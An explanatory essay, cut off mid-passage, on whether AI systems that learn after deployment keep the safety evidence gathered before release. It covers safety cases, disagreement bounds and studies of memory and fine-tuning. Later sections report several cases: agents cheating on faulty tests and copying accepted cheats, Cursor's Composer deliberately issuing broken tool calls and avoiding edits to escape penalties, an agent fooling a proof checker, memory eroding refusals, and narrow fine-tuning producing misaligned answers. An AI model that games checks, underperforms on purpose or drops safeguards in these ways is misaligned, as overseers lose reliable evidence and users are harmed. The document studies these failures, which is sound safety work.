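# Does learning after deployment invalidate the safety evidence gathered before it?

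## What are adaptive systems and pre-deployment safety evidence?

An adaptive system is one whose response to the same input can change after deployment because of what it has experienced. A chat assistant that stores notes about its users is adaptive, and so is a flight controller that retunes itself in the air. A frozen system carries nothing over from one use to the next and changes only when its developer replaces it. A basic pocket calculator is frozen because it gives 56 for seven times eight no matter what its owner calculated before.

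Before a system goes into use, its developer, and sometimes a regulator or an outside evaluator, wants reasons to believe that it is safe. Engineers test it, analyse its design and occasionally prove mathematically that it cannot do certain things. This pre-deployment evidence concerns the system as it was when they examined it, which for a frozen system is also the version people use. An adaptive system may change after the examination, and how much of the evidence still counts then is an open question for language models, aircraft control and medical software.

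The weights of large language models, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, have mostly stayed frozen after deployment. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes their usual life cycle as four consecutive steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluation depends on the freezing. When a government institute checks a model for dangerous capabilities, its report stays relevant because the developer releases the same model the institute tested. Developers do update their models, but in separate phases: they collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and release it. Barez contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from the ones the evaluators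 tested, though nobody decided to release a new version.

### In-context, memory-based and weight learning

A system can store what it learns in its weights or elsewhere. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to study the course of a system's learning as well as its state at release. It sorts adaptation into three levels according to where the system stores what it learns.

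In-context learning, their level CL1, happens within one session. A language model's context window is the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and it includes the earlier turns of the conversation. If someone tells a chatbot at the start of a chat that she is a beginner at chess, she gets simpler explanations for the rest of that chat. A new chat starts with an empty window, so the explanations go back to the default.

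Memory-based learning (CL2) leaves the model's weights unchanged but adds a store of information that outlasts the session. For example, an assistant might note that a user is vegetarian, then suggest dinners without meat in a new conversation a week later. The store may hold notes, documents that the system looks up, or written instructions that an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) saves for reuse.

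Weight learning (CL3) changes the system's parameters. For example, when programmers accept some of a code editor's autocomplete suggestions and ignore others, the developer's training software can adjust the weights slightly so that later suggestions are more like the accepted ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place systems that modify their own architecture at this level.

One product can combine all three. Memory-based and weight learning can also run separately for each user, or centrally, with everyone's experience feeding one shared system. This matters for testing because per-user learning produces as many diverging systems as there are users, while central learning produces a single system that changes over time.

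Barez uses a narrower definition, reserving the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treating memory as a form of lookup. Barez separates the two because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. This makes it useful to keep the levels apart when something has gone wrong. The wider definition is more useful for judging old test results, because a test records how a system responds, and a note in memory can change the response without changing the weights.

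### The learned state and the update rule

All three levels fit one description. The learned state is everything in the system that experience can alter and that affects later behaviour: context, memories, weights. Write it $z_t$ at step $t$. Given an input $x_t$, the system draws its output $y_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the state as well as the input:

$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_t, x_t)$$

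The surroundings then return some feedback $r_t$, such as a click, a correction or an error message. An update rule $U$, the procedure that turns experience into a new learned state, does the rest:

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

This notation slightly simplifies that of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who number sessions and turns separately. In a frozen system the state never changes, so $z_t = z_0$ at every step and the distribution of outputs depends only on the input. For the chess beginner, $U$ appends each turn to the context and clears the context when the session ends. For the vegetarian, $U$ adds a line to a file, and for the code editor, $U$ is a training step. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of updating one small language model, uses an equally general update operator, which may change weights, edit a prompt, write to memory or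 do nothing.

A commercial product shows what such a rule looks like in practice. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The input is the state of the code, the output is a suggestion or nothing, and the feedback is whether the programmer accepts. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

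$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one quarter. The training method, a policy gradient, makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely and outputs that earned a low one less likely. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when it puts the chance of acceptance at 25% or more. The version that Cursor made its default offered 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

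The policy gradient also explains why use and training merge in a product like this. The calculation needs samples from the model being trained. After one update, the recorded reactions belong to an outdated model, so the team has to send the new model out to users to get fresh ones. The user signal that this $U$ responds to is acceptance, although Cursor's full reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. The security of the suggested code affects the learning only to the extent that programmers notice it and accept or reject the suggestion accordingly.

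### What a safety case contains

Developers of safety-critical systems use their pre-deployment evidence to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. The main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The developer describes the system, the component and the environment as context for this claim, and states the assumptions so that others can challenge them. The argument then divides the claim into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it.

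The safety requirement at the top of the argument can be far removed from the measurement at the bottom. One example in the guidance starts with the requirement that, when a driverless car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the neural network, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian in the image be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A tester can measure the boxes, but the results are relevant to safety only through the argument above them, which assumes a particular network in a particular car.

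In cancer screening from X-ray images, another example in the guidance, a safety claim depends on much more than a single test result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers run version 1.0 of the software on 1,000 images from patients with cancer, all from one type of X-ray machine, and the software flags 950 of them. Allowing for sampling error, the true detection rate probably lies between about 93.6% and 96.4%. The developer therefore claims that the software will miss fewer than 7% of cancers at a certain hospital, arguing that the test images resemble the hospital's own. The developer is assuming, among other things, that the hospital uses the same type of machine and that a clinician looks at every image independently. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to document both points, because performance may vary between types of device, and even between configurations of one type,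 and because the amount of human checking affects how well the software has to perform.

The "95%" is shorthand for a score $R(z_0, D)$, where $z_0$ is the state of the software on the day of the test and $D$ is the circumstances in which the images arose. If either changes, the score describes a combination that is no longer in use. The margin of error covers only how much the score might have differed with another 1,000 images from the same source, not the effect of a different network or machine.

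The AMLAS guidance focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and finish training before it goes into service, so $z_0$ stays fixed. This was the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems when the guidance appeared.

### Releases, learning and a changing world

Suppose that a year later the hospital finds its software missing more cancers than stated in the safety case. The developer may have released version 2.0, which replaced the starting state $z_0$ with a new one. Such a release has a date and someone responsible for it, and it gives testers time to repeat their work. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from their definition of continual learning, along with one-off retraining that a user orders, because neither is a continuous and autonomous response to experience.

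The software may have learned during use, for instance by adjusting itself each time a radiologist overruled it. Its state would then have moved from $z_0$ to $z_t$ in small steps, possibly thousands, with no obvious point at which to test it again.

The software can also stay the same while the hospital changes around it, so that $D$ becomes $D'$. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and vary with demand and capacity. If beds run short and only sicker patients are admitted, a frozen model is applied to a population that its testers never sampled. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* divides change in the world more finely. A system may meet a new domain, or the data for its existing task may drift slowly, as company filings do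 from year to year. Single facts may change overnight. An agent's own earlier actions may also change its surroundings.

Freezing a system therefore holds $z$ constant but not $D$, so the safety evidence can still stop applying, and the model can become unsafe, as the world changes. Learning might even help, since software that adjusts to the hospital's new X-ray machine could well be safer than software that cannot. Adaptive systems are harder to assess because changes in $z$ and $D$ affect each other. The system's outputs influence what its users send next, and those inputs shape its next state.

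### Which deployed systems learn today

In-context learning is nearly universal in products built on language models, since any chatbot that uses the previous message to write its reply does it. Memory is now common too. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback with a feature called "auto memory". These two well-known products are therefore already adaptive systems, even if their weights don't change.

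Updating a model's weights from live use is rarer, and Cursor offers the clearest public account of it. In September 2025, its Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues observed that most other providers released a new named model every few months. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes the more usual practice for a very similar feature. GitHub's engineers train dozens of candidate models, evaluate them and ship an improved one as a distinct release.

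By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, distils them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

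Composer has features of both weight learning and an ordinary release. Each checkpoint stays fixed for some hours and passes tests before deployment, much like an ordinary new version. But the content of each change comes from users' reactions rather than a developer's plan, so weight learning seems the better label. Some of the changes were unwelcome. The team at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid penalties by deliberately issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. The team credits monitoring, not pre-deployment tests, with catching this second problem, and fixed both by changing the reward.

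Composer changed on a five-hour cycle in March 2026, but it may no longer change at that pace. By early November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under its models.

There is no public sign that the companies with the most capable general-purpose models update weights continuously from conversations with users. Barez wrote in January 2026 that deployed models such as Claude learn nothing from those conversations, and that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably some way off. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changes to weights after deployment as a matter of research, although Cursor's products, which serve only programmers, are an exception. Neither statement comes from the developers, and Barez concedes that outsiders can tell little about how often the companies update their models.

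Some firms want to go further and give different customers different weights. Cursor's team is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. The founders of the start-up Engram say on Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they aim to put a team's knowledge into the model's weights, to give it the knowledge of a company that an employee has after several years. Cursor can run its tests on one shared checkpoint every five hours, but if a thousand customers each had their own weights, there would be a thousand checkpoints to test.

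## Which safety evidence survives a change in the system?

A thousand diverging checkpoints would be less of a problem if the tests of the original model still counted for all of them. Several researchers doubt that they do, and their points add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Tests before release measure how the system behaves in one state, $z_0$.
2. In use the system learns, so its state moves from $z_0$ to some later $z_t$.
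3. Learning can alter any part of the system that safe behaviour depends on.
4. Nobody can tell from the old test results how much the behaviour has changed.
5. Nobody can repeat the tests as often as the state changes.

If all five hold, the tests no longer support any claim about the safety of the system in use.

### Why the premises are plausible

The gap between $z_0$ and $z_t$ follows from the definition of an adaptive system. In the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) illustrates this gap with model cards, the documents in which developers publish a model's test results. A model card describes the model at release, and Chan warns that readers cannot assume the results still hold once the model starts to change.

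Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is mainly concerned that learning can change the parts of a model that matter for safety. In a thought experiment, a model called CodeBot refuses to write malware when tested. Users sometimes object to a refusal, and most of those who do have legitimate aims. A model that learns from user satisfaction will pick up this pattern and refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Nothing protects the refusals, because learning adjusts the same weights that encode them. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, so a model could forget its safety training like any other skill. The thought experiment can't show how much real systems change, which has to be measured.

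Developers usually train a model for general ability first and for safe conduct afterwards, so safety training can correct habits from the earlier stages. In the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Terry and co-authors call this a last-mover advantage. They argue that continual learning removes it, because whatever the model learns in use comes after safety training. They expect much more severe risks if the updates are hard to interpret and can take the model arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that developers tested.

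A small change to a model's training data can have a large effect. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out that developers may be unable to predict how even minor changes to the data will affect a model. A later section explains a proof that black-box tests cannot settle the question.

In the February 2026 version of the talk, Chan considers current testing methods too expensive to run continually, so retesting after every change may not be practical. One scenario in the talk gives every Fortune 500 company its own model, updated every minute, which would make 720,000 new states a day. Developers could not repeat the original safety training at that pace either. Chan and Barez both point out that a system that learns from test sessions as it does from ordinary use may learn to pass tests rather than to be safe. More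 frequent testing could therefore make the results less reliable.

Aviation researchers raised the same problem before chatbots were common. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) wrote that learning in operation can invalidate an accepted safety case. They suggested revising the written argument between missions and calculating a running measure of confidence during them.

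### Four ways for evidence to carry over

The premises show that old results do not automatically apply to the changed system, but they do not show that those results are worthless. A test of $z_0$ can still support a claim about $z_t$ if there is good reason to think that an update did no harm. The premises also cover only tests of a snapshot, and developers can collect other kinds of evidence.

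An insulin pump might learn from a patient's glucose readings how much insulin to give with each meal. Before release, the developer might run a trial of several hundred meals, prove that the update rule keeps the learned dosing factor within a fixed range, test a separate circuit that stops the motor at 10 units, and measure how often its release checks catch faulty software. After a month of learning, the pump is no longer in the state that the trial tested. The other three results concern things that the learning has not changed: the update rule, the circuit's limit on behaviour, and the process that checks changes.

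Old evidence can carry over to a changed system in four ways: the change doesn't alter what the testers examined, the new version is close to the old one, the tested property is invariant under the change, or a new check replaces the old one.

The pump's dosing software cannot rewire its circuit, so the circuit test is as valid after a month of learning as on the first day. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies similar reasoning to a law firm that uses a language model to draft research memos. After an update, the firm needs to re-examine only those steps of the argument whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed. If the model changes materially, the firm needs new measurements of the model's output, but it can often keep the task definitions, reference standards and scoring rules, along with evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. It may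 be hard to tell which parts are unchanged. For example, the same lawyers may check the memos, but they may catch fewer mistakes if the new model makes subtler ones. If the provider does not disclose enough to show what changed, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional authorisation.

An invariant holds in every state that the update rule can reach. To establish one, engineers show that a property $P$ holds at the start and that no update can break it:

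$$P(z_0), \quad\text{and}\quad P(z) \Rightarrow P(U(z,x,y,r)) \ \text{ for all } x, y, r.$$

The property then holds after the first update and, by the same reasoning, after every later one. Suppose the pump multiplies the grams of carbohydrate in a meal by a learned factor, and the update rule resets any factor outside the range 0.05 to 0.15 to the nearest limit. The dose for a 60-gram meal will then always be between 3 and 9 units, even in states that no one tested. The proof doesn't establish whether 9 units is safe for this patient today.

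Developers can also test the changed system again instead of relying on earlier results. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before deploying it, so each set of results has to stay valid for only about five hours. The test procedure carries over from one checkpoint to the next, so the safety argument depends on how reliably it catches dangerous checkpoints. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If 1% of them were dangerous and the tests caught 95% of those, roughly one dangerous checkpoint a year would still reach users.

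Chan suggests testing relations between outputs, for example that a driverless car obeys traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Such a test still works after the laws change because it does not depend on a fixed list of correct answers. Chan says these tests are probably not enough by themselves, and knew of no one who had used them in continual learning.

Barez does not treat the problem as hopeless either, and the same essay proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, a separation between stable safety components and the parts that learn, and continuous certification. These correspond to closeness, leaving the tested part alone and replacing the check. Barez describes none of them as fully developed, and also proposes tracking the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, which a later section examines. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether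 anyone can make these methods work for a given system.

### What a close version inherits

Closeness can be put into numbers. Suppose the old and new versions receive the same inputs, and whether a decision counts as a failure depends only on the situation and the decision. Whenever the new version fails, it has either made the same decision as the old version, which then failed too, or made a different one. Therefore

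$$\Pr(\text{new fails}) \le \Pr(\text{old fails}) + \Pr(\text{decisions differ}).$$

Writing $q_0$ and $q_t$ for the old and new failure rates and $\rho$ for the disagreement rate gives

$$q_t \le q_0 + \rho.$$

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves a form of the bound that also covers errors of differing severity. He calls the bound elementary and traces the use of disagreement on unlabelled data to papers from 2004 and 2005. The bound is practical because a developer can measure $\rho$ without knowing the right answers, by running both versions of the system on the same traffic and counting how often they differ.

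Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between several routes for each trip, and it completes 3,000 independent test trips without an accident. If its true accident rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The robot then learns in use and chooses a different route on 2% of trips. The same 3,000 trials now support only an upper bound of

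$$0.1\% + 2\% = 2.1\%,$$

which is 21 times as high. In 100,000 trips, the original evidence allowed for about 100 accidents, and it now allows for about 2,100. These figures treat the 2% as known. If the developer estimates it from a sample, the bound needs a further margin.

The 2.1% is a worst case, which would occur only if every new route led to an accident and no change prevented one. If one in a hundred of the new routes led to an accident, the update would add 0.02 percentage points, not 2. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports an outcome far from the worst case. Training a language model on medical material changed 9.9% of its decisions outside medicine, yet its accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points. A developer could not have assumed that the changes would stay within medicine, because only about 7–36% of the decisions altered by the paper's domain and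 policy updates fell inside the intended area.

The worst case, in which every changed decision is a failure, is easier to reach when a system has only two options. Suppose a chatbot correctly refused all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, and after an update it decides differently on 2% of them. It now complies with those 60 requests, so all 60 changes are failures.

Some safety claims are too demanding for the bound to be much use. If a robot's accident rate must stay below one in a million trips, changing 0.1% of its decisions raises the upper bound about a thousandfold. The bound also grows with repeated updates, reaching $q_0 + k\rho$ after $k$ updates that each alter a share $\rho$ of decisions. At 2% per update, it passes 100% at the fiftieth update, which a system updated every five hours would reach in less than eleven days. It is better to compare the current version directly with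 the tested one, because a later update may alter the same decisions again or reverse an earlier change.

The bound also requires decisions that can match exactly before and after learning. Learning may slightly change nearly every dose the insulin pump gives, which would push the disagreement rate toward 100% even if all the doses remained safe. Chatbots seldom repeat a reply word for word. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to score, because the judge's verdict may depend on more than the decision. The comparison must also use the same inputs. If the robot's new routes change the warehouse traffic, its next trips no longer resemble those in the test.

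A developer can improve on the worst-case bound by reviewing the test trips that the update changes. If the new version would take a different route on about 60 of the 3,000 test trips, and a review finds all 60 safe, then it has passed 3,000 trials and the 0.1% bound holds again, provided it did not learn from the test trips. Statistical checks of updates build on this idea of reviewing only what changed.

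Reliability engineers have a related method that relies on judgement about the new system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and then calculates the most pessimistic result consistent with them. The method can support claims about a replacement system, or about the same system in a new environment, when there is evidence that failures are no more likely than before. An assessor can't assume this about a system that has been learning, because learning may have made failures more likely.

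### What developers must redo after retraining

Picardi and colleagues explain that, under current practice, a retrained model needs a full reassessment and a new safety case. They propose an alternative called transfer assurance, which keeps parts of the safety case fixed and reassesses the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a network fixed and train the remaining layers on new data.

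The process has three stages. During initial development, the developer builds the component and its safety case according to the AMLAS guidance, then reviews the case for assumptions that could fail and creates monitors for them. Change analysis begins when a monitor raises an alarm or the developer wants to improve the model. Human experts judge how the change affects the safety case, and they may find that restricting where the system operates is enough. If it isn't, the developer begins redevelopment by retraining the model, repeating only some of the AMLAS activities and updating the monitors.

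Suppose a car's object detector has to learn a new subclass of vehicle, such as electric scooters. The developer collects a small set of images, relabels some old ones and justifies both steps. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the historic data and the frozen portions of the network may not need new assurance work. This seems reasonable for the data, because most of the old images and labels are unchanged. The frozen layers also compute what they did before, but retrained layers now process their output, so the developer needs to retest how well the detector recognizes pedestrians.

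The paper outlines a process but does not report a trial of it. It covers only offline retraining in batches and does not yet offer a strategy for the partial assurance of models that learn incrementally.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, sort the work by the part that changes. A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, which a robot can use to compare plans before it moves. Their survey pairs four kinds of change with the evidence that each may undermine, shown here for a warehouse robot:

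| What changes | Its role in the robot | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns camera images into an internal description of the scene | Calibration: how well the robot's confidence in that description matches its accuracy |
| Dynamics model | Predicts what will happen after each possible action | Uncertainty margins, and filters that use the predictions to block dangerous actions |
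| Cost function | Scores the predicted outcomes | The ranking of plans from best to worst |
| Sensors or software | Supply the images and run the calculations | Timing limits, such as how soon the robot reacts to an obstacle |

A new cost function need not affect the evidence about how well the robot sees, so the developer could concentrate on how the robot ranks plans. This works only if the developer knows which part changed. Wang and colleagues note that one model update can affect the internal description, the calibration, the ranking, the monitors' thresholds and the fit with backup systems at once. They also found that benchmarks rarely test a sequence of updates. The studies they reviewed of continually learning world models measure forgetting and task performance, which could miss a robot that delivers parcels just as quickly but passes closer to people.

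### Frozen systems and old evidence

Safety evidence for a frozen system can also stop being valid when the system's surroundings change, as with the intensive-care models mentioned earlier. Picardi and colleagues give the example of an object classifier that is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so it makes an error about once every 77 hours. If the object starts appearing every hour, the same classifier makes an error about once every 7.7 hours.

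People's habits can change as well. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn that wrong assumptions about how people interact with a system often lead to breakdowns, and that the safety case from the design stage may not be enough once the system is in operation. The cancer-screening software in the previous section relies on a clinician to look at every image independently. If clinicians come to trust the software and only glance at the images it clears, they will catch fewer of its mistakes.

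These examples weaken the case for freezing, since a frozen system also needs monitoring and occasional retesting. But freezing makes evidence easier to accumulate. If the warehouse robot stays frozen and completes 300,000 trips without an accident in conditions like those of the test, all of them count as trials of the same system, and the 95% upper bound on its accident rate falls to about 0.001%. If it learns after every trip, each trip tests a different state, and the current state has no record of its own. The earlier trips still count as evidence of safety, but only as far as the developer can show that later learning has not made the robot more dangerous.

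## How much does safe behaviour change when deployed AI systems learn?

Researchers can measure whether learning has made a system more dangerous by giving it the same test before and after. For language models, the test is often a set of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it successfully carries out. The two need not add up to 100%, since a model may attempt a harmful task and fail.

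### Learning within a session

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

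Other agents worked in teams and could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from differences between the problems, because agents are probably more likely to cheat on the same problems as their teammates. Vaid therefore also wrote the files in advance and varied only the number of cheats in them. Going from no accepted cheat to one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in the file.

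Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Cheating also carried over within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem, where the file was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to a new session. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

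### Learning through memory

A cheat can spread from one agent to others through a shared store. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted the cheat. The agents were proving mathematical statements, and their platform added every accepted proof to a common library. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker and noted it in its own memory for future runs. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs when they searched the library for good technique.

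The largest published change from memory alone comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and let it work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent summarised its past attempts into strategies, which the researchers placed in its context while they gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%).

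The same team tested what agents learn from feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 cases, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new query. Without the history, none of the seven models did anything unsafe. With it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, choosing the action that had earned good ratings before. In one medical case, an agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. The researchers deliberately put a tempting pattern in these histories, so the 60% figure measures how susceptible the models are to such histories, not how often they arise.

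In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless experience. The agents completed ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored lessons from them, and retrieved the three most relevant lessons for each new task. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART (a set of 100 harmful browser tasks), 3 to 12 on household hazards, and about 2 to 7 on a broader set of web tasks.

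Longer prompts can impair a model's judgement whatever they contain, so the team also ran a control. They removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The attack success rates on BrowserART were as follows:

| Model | Before learning | With retrieved lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
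| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore explains most of the change. The lessons describe how to complete tasks and hardly ever when to stop, so a lesson about lighting a stove can also help the agent start a fire when someone asks for one. Human annotators read the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe. In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, they found that the lessons had mainly taught the agent to format its answers correctly. The agent had looked cautious in the first test of these cases because it had failed to carry out the instructions properly.

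The team also followed one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Its attack success rate on the broader web benchmark rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to the starting level. The rise amounts to only about 20 of the benchmark's 657 cases, so its size is uncertain.

When agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored their own refusals in memory, the attack success rate rose much less. But these agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too readily. Memory can make an agent more likely to comply or more likely to refuse, depending on what it stores.

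An agent can cause more harm over time just because its work gets harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an email assistant working through an Enron mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated with or without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 queries. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the same model without memory did not, and the unsafe content came from memory.

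In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, violation rates rose as interactions accumulated, reaching roughly 30–50% for designs that search their whole history. A violation might be putting one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another. Rates for a design that recalls only recent exchanges stayed flat, often at 10–20%. The upward trend mostly persisted when the order of past interactions was shuffled, so the amount stored mattered more than the sequence. The researchers had picked queries that caused trouble in a pilot run, and they warn against reading these rates as the frequency of violations in real offices. On randomly chosen queries, the trend was the same but the rates were lower.

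### Learning in the weights

Evidence on weight learning comes mostly from one-off fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on a chosen dataset, test it and stop. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the early reference point, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still study the effect. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) measures how robust a model's safety is by how much attack success rises after training on school mathematics problems.

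In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a security class. The assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered more than the code itself.

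These experiments show what a single update can do. In ordinary use, nobody assembles 6,000 examples of the same fault, and the experiments cannot show how often such data would arise or what would happen over hundreds of small updates with tests in between.

Self-training is somewhat closer to learning after deployment, because the model generates its own data. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and earns a reward when the code runs correctly. They measured the model's safety every 10 steps over 200 training steps, and it gradually declined throughout, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

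### Why some updates disturb less

The training method makes a large difference. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy learning, which Cursor uses for its models, the model generates answers with its current weights and learns from their scores. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured their average accuracy on others. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers lowered that accuracy by 5.6 to 38.5 percentage points. GRPO, a common form of on-policy reinforcement learning, never lowered it by more than 3.4 points.

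On-policy learning mostly changes how often a model gives answers it already gives sometimes, while imitation can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever have given. Chen and colleagues found that even supervised training did little damage when the model wrote fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills better at the same level of new skill. But its tests mainly covered general abilities such as reasoning and programming, and Chen and colleagues averaged two safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so neither result shows how well refusals in particular survive.

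Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested safety directly. They looked at models rewarded for verifiably correct answers in mathematics and coding, and found that on five sets of harmful prompts these models stayed as safe as before or became safer. Their theory gives a condition for this. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for departing from the starting model. For a given prompt, the ideal trained model multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by a weight that grows with its reward $g(y)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

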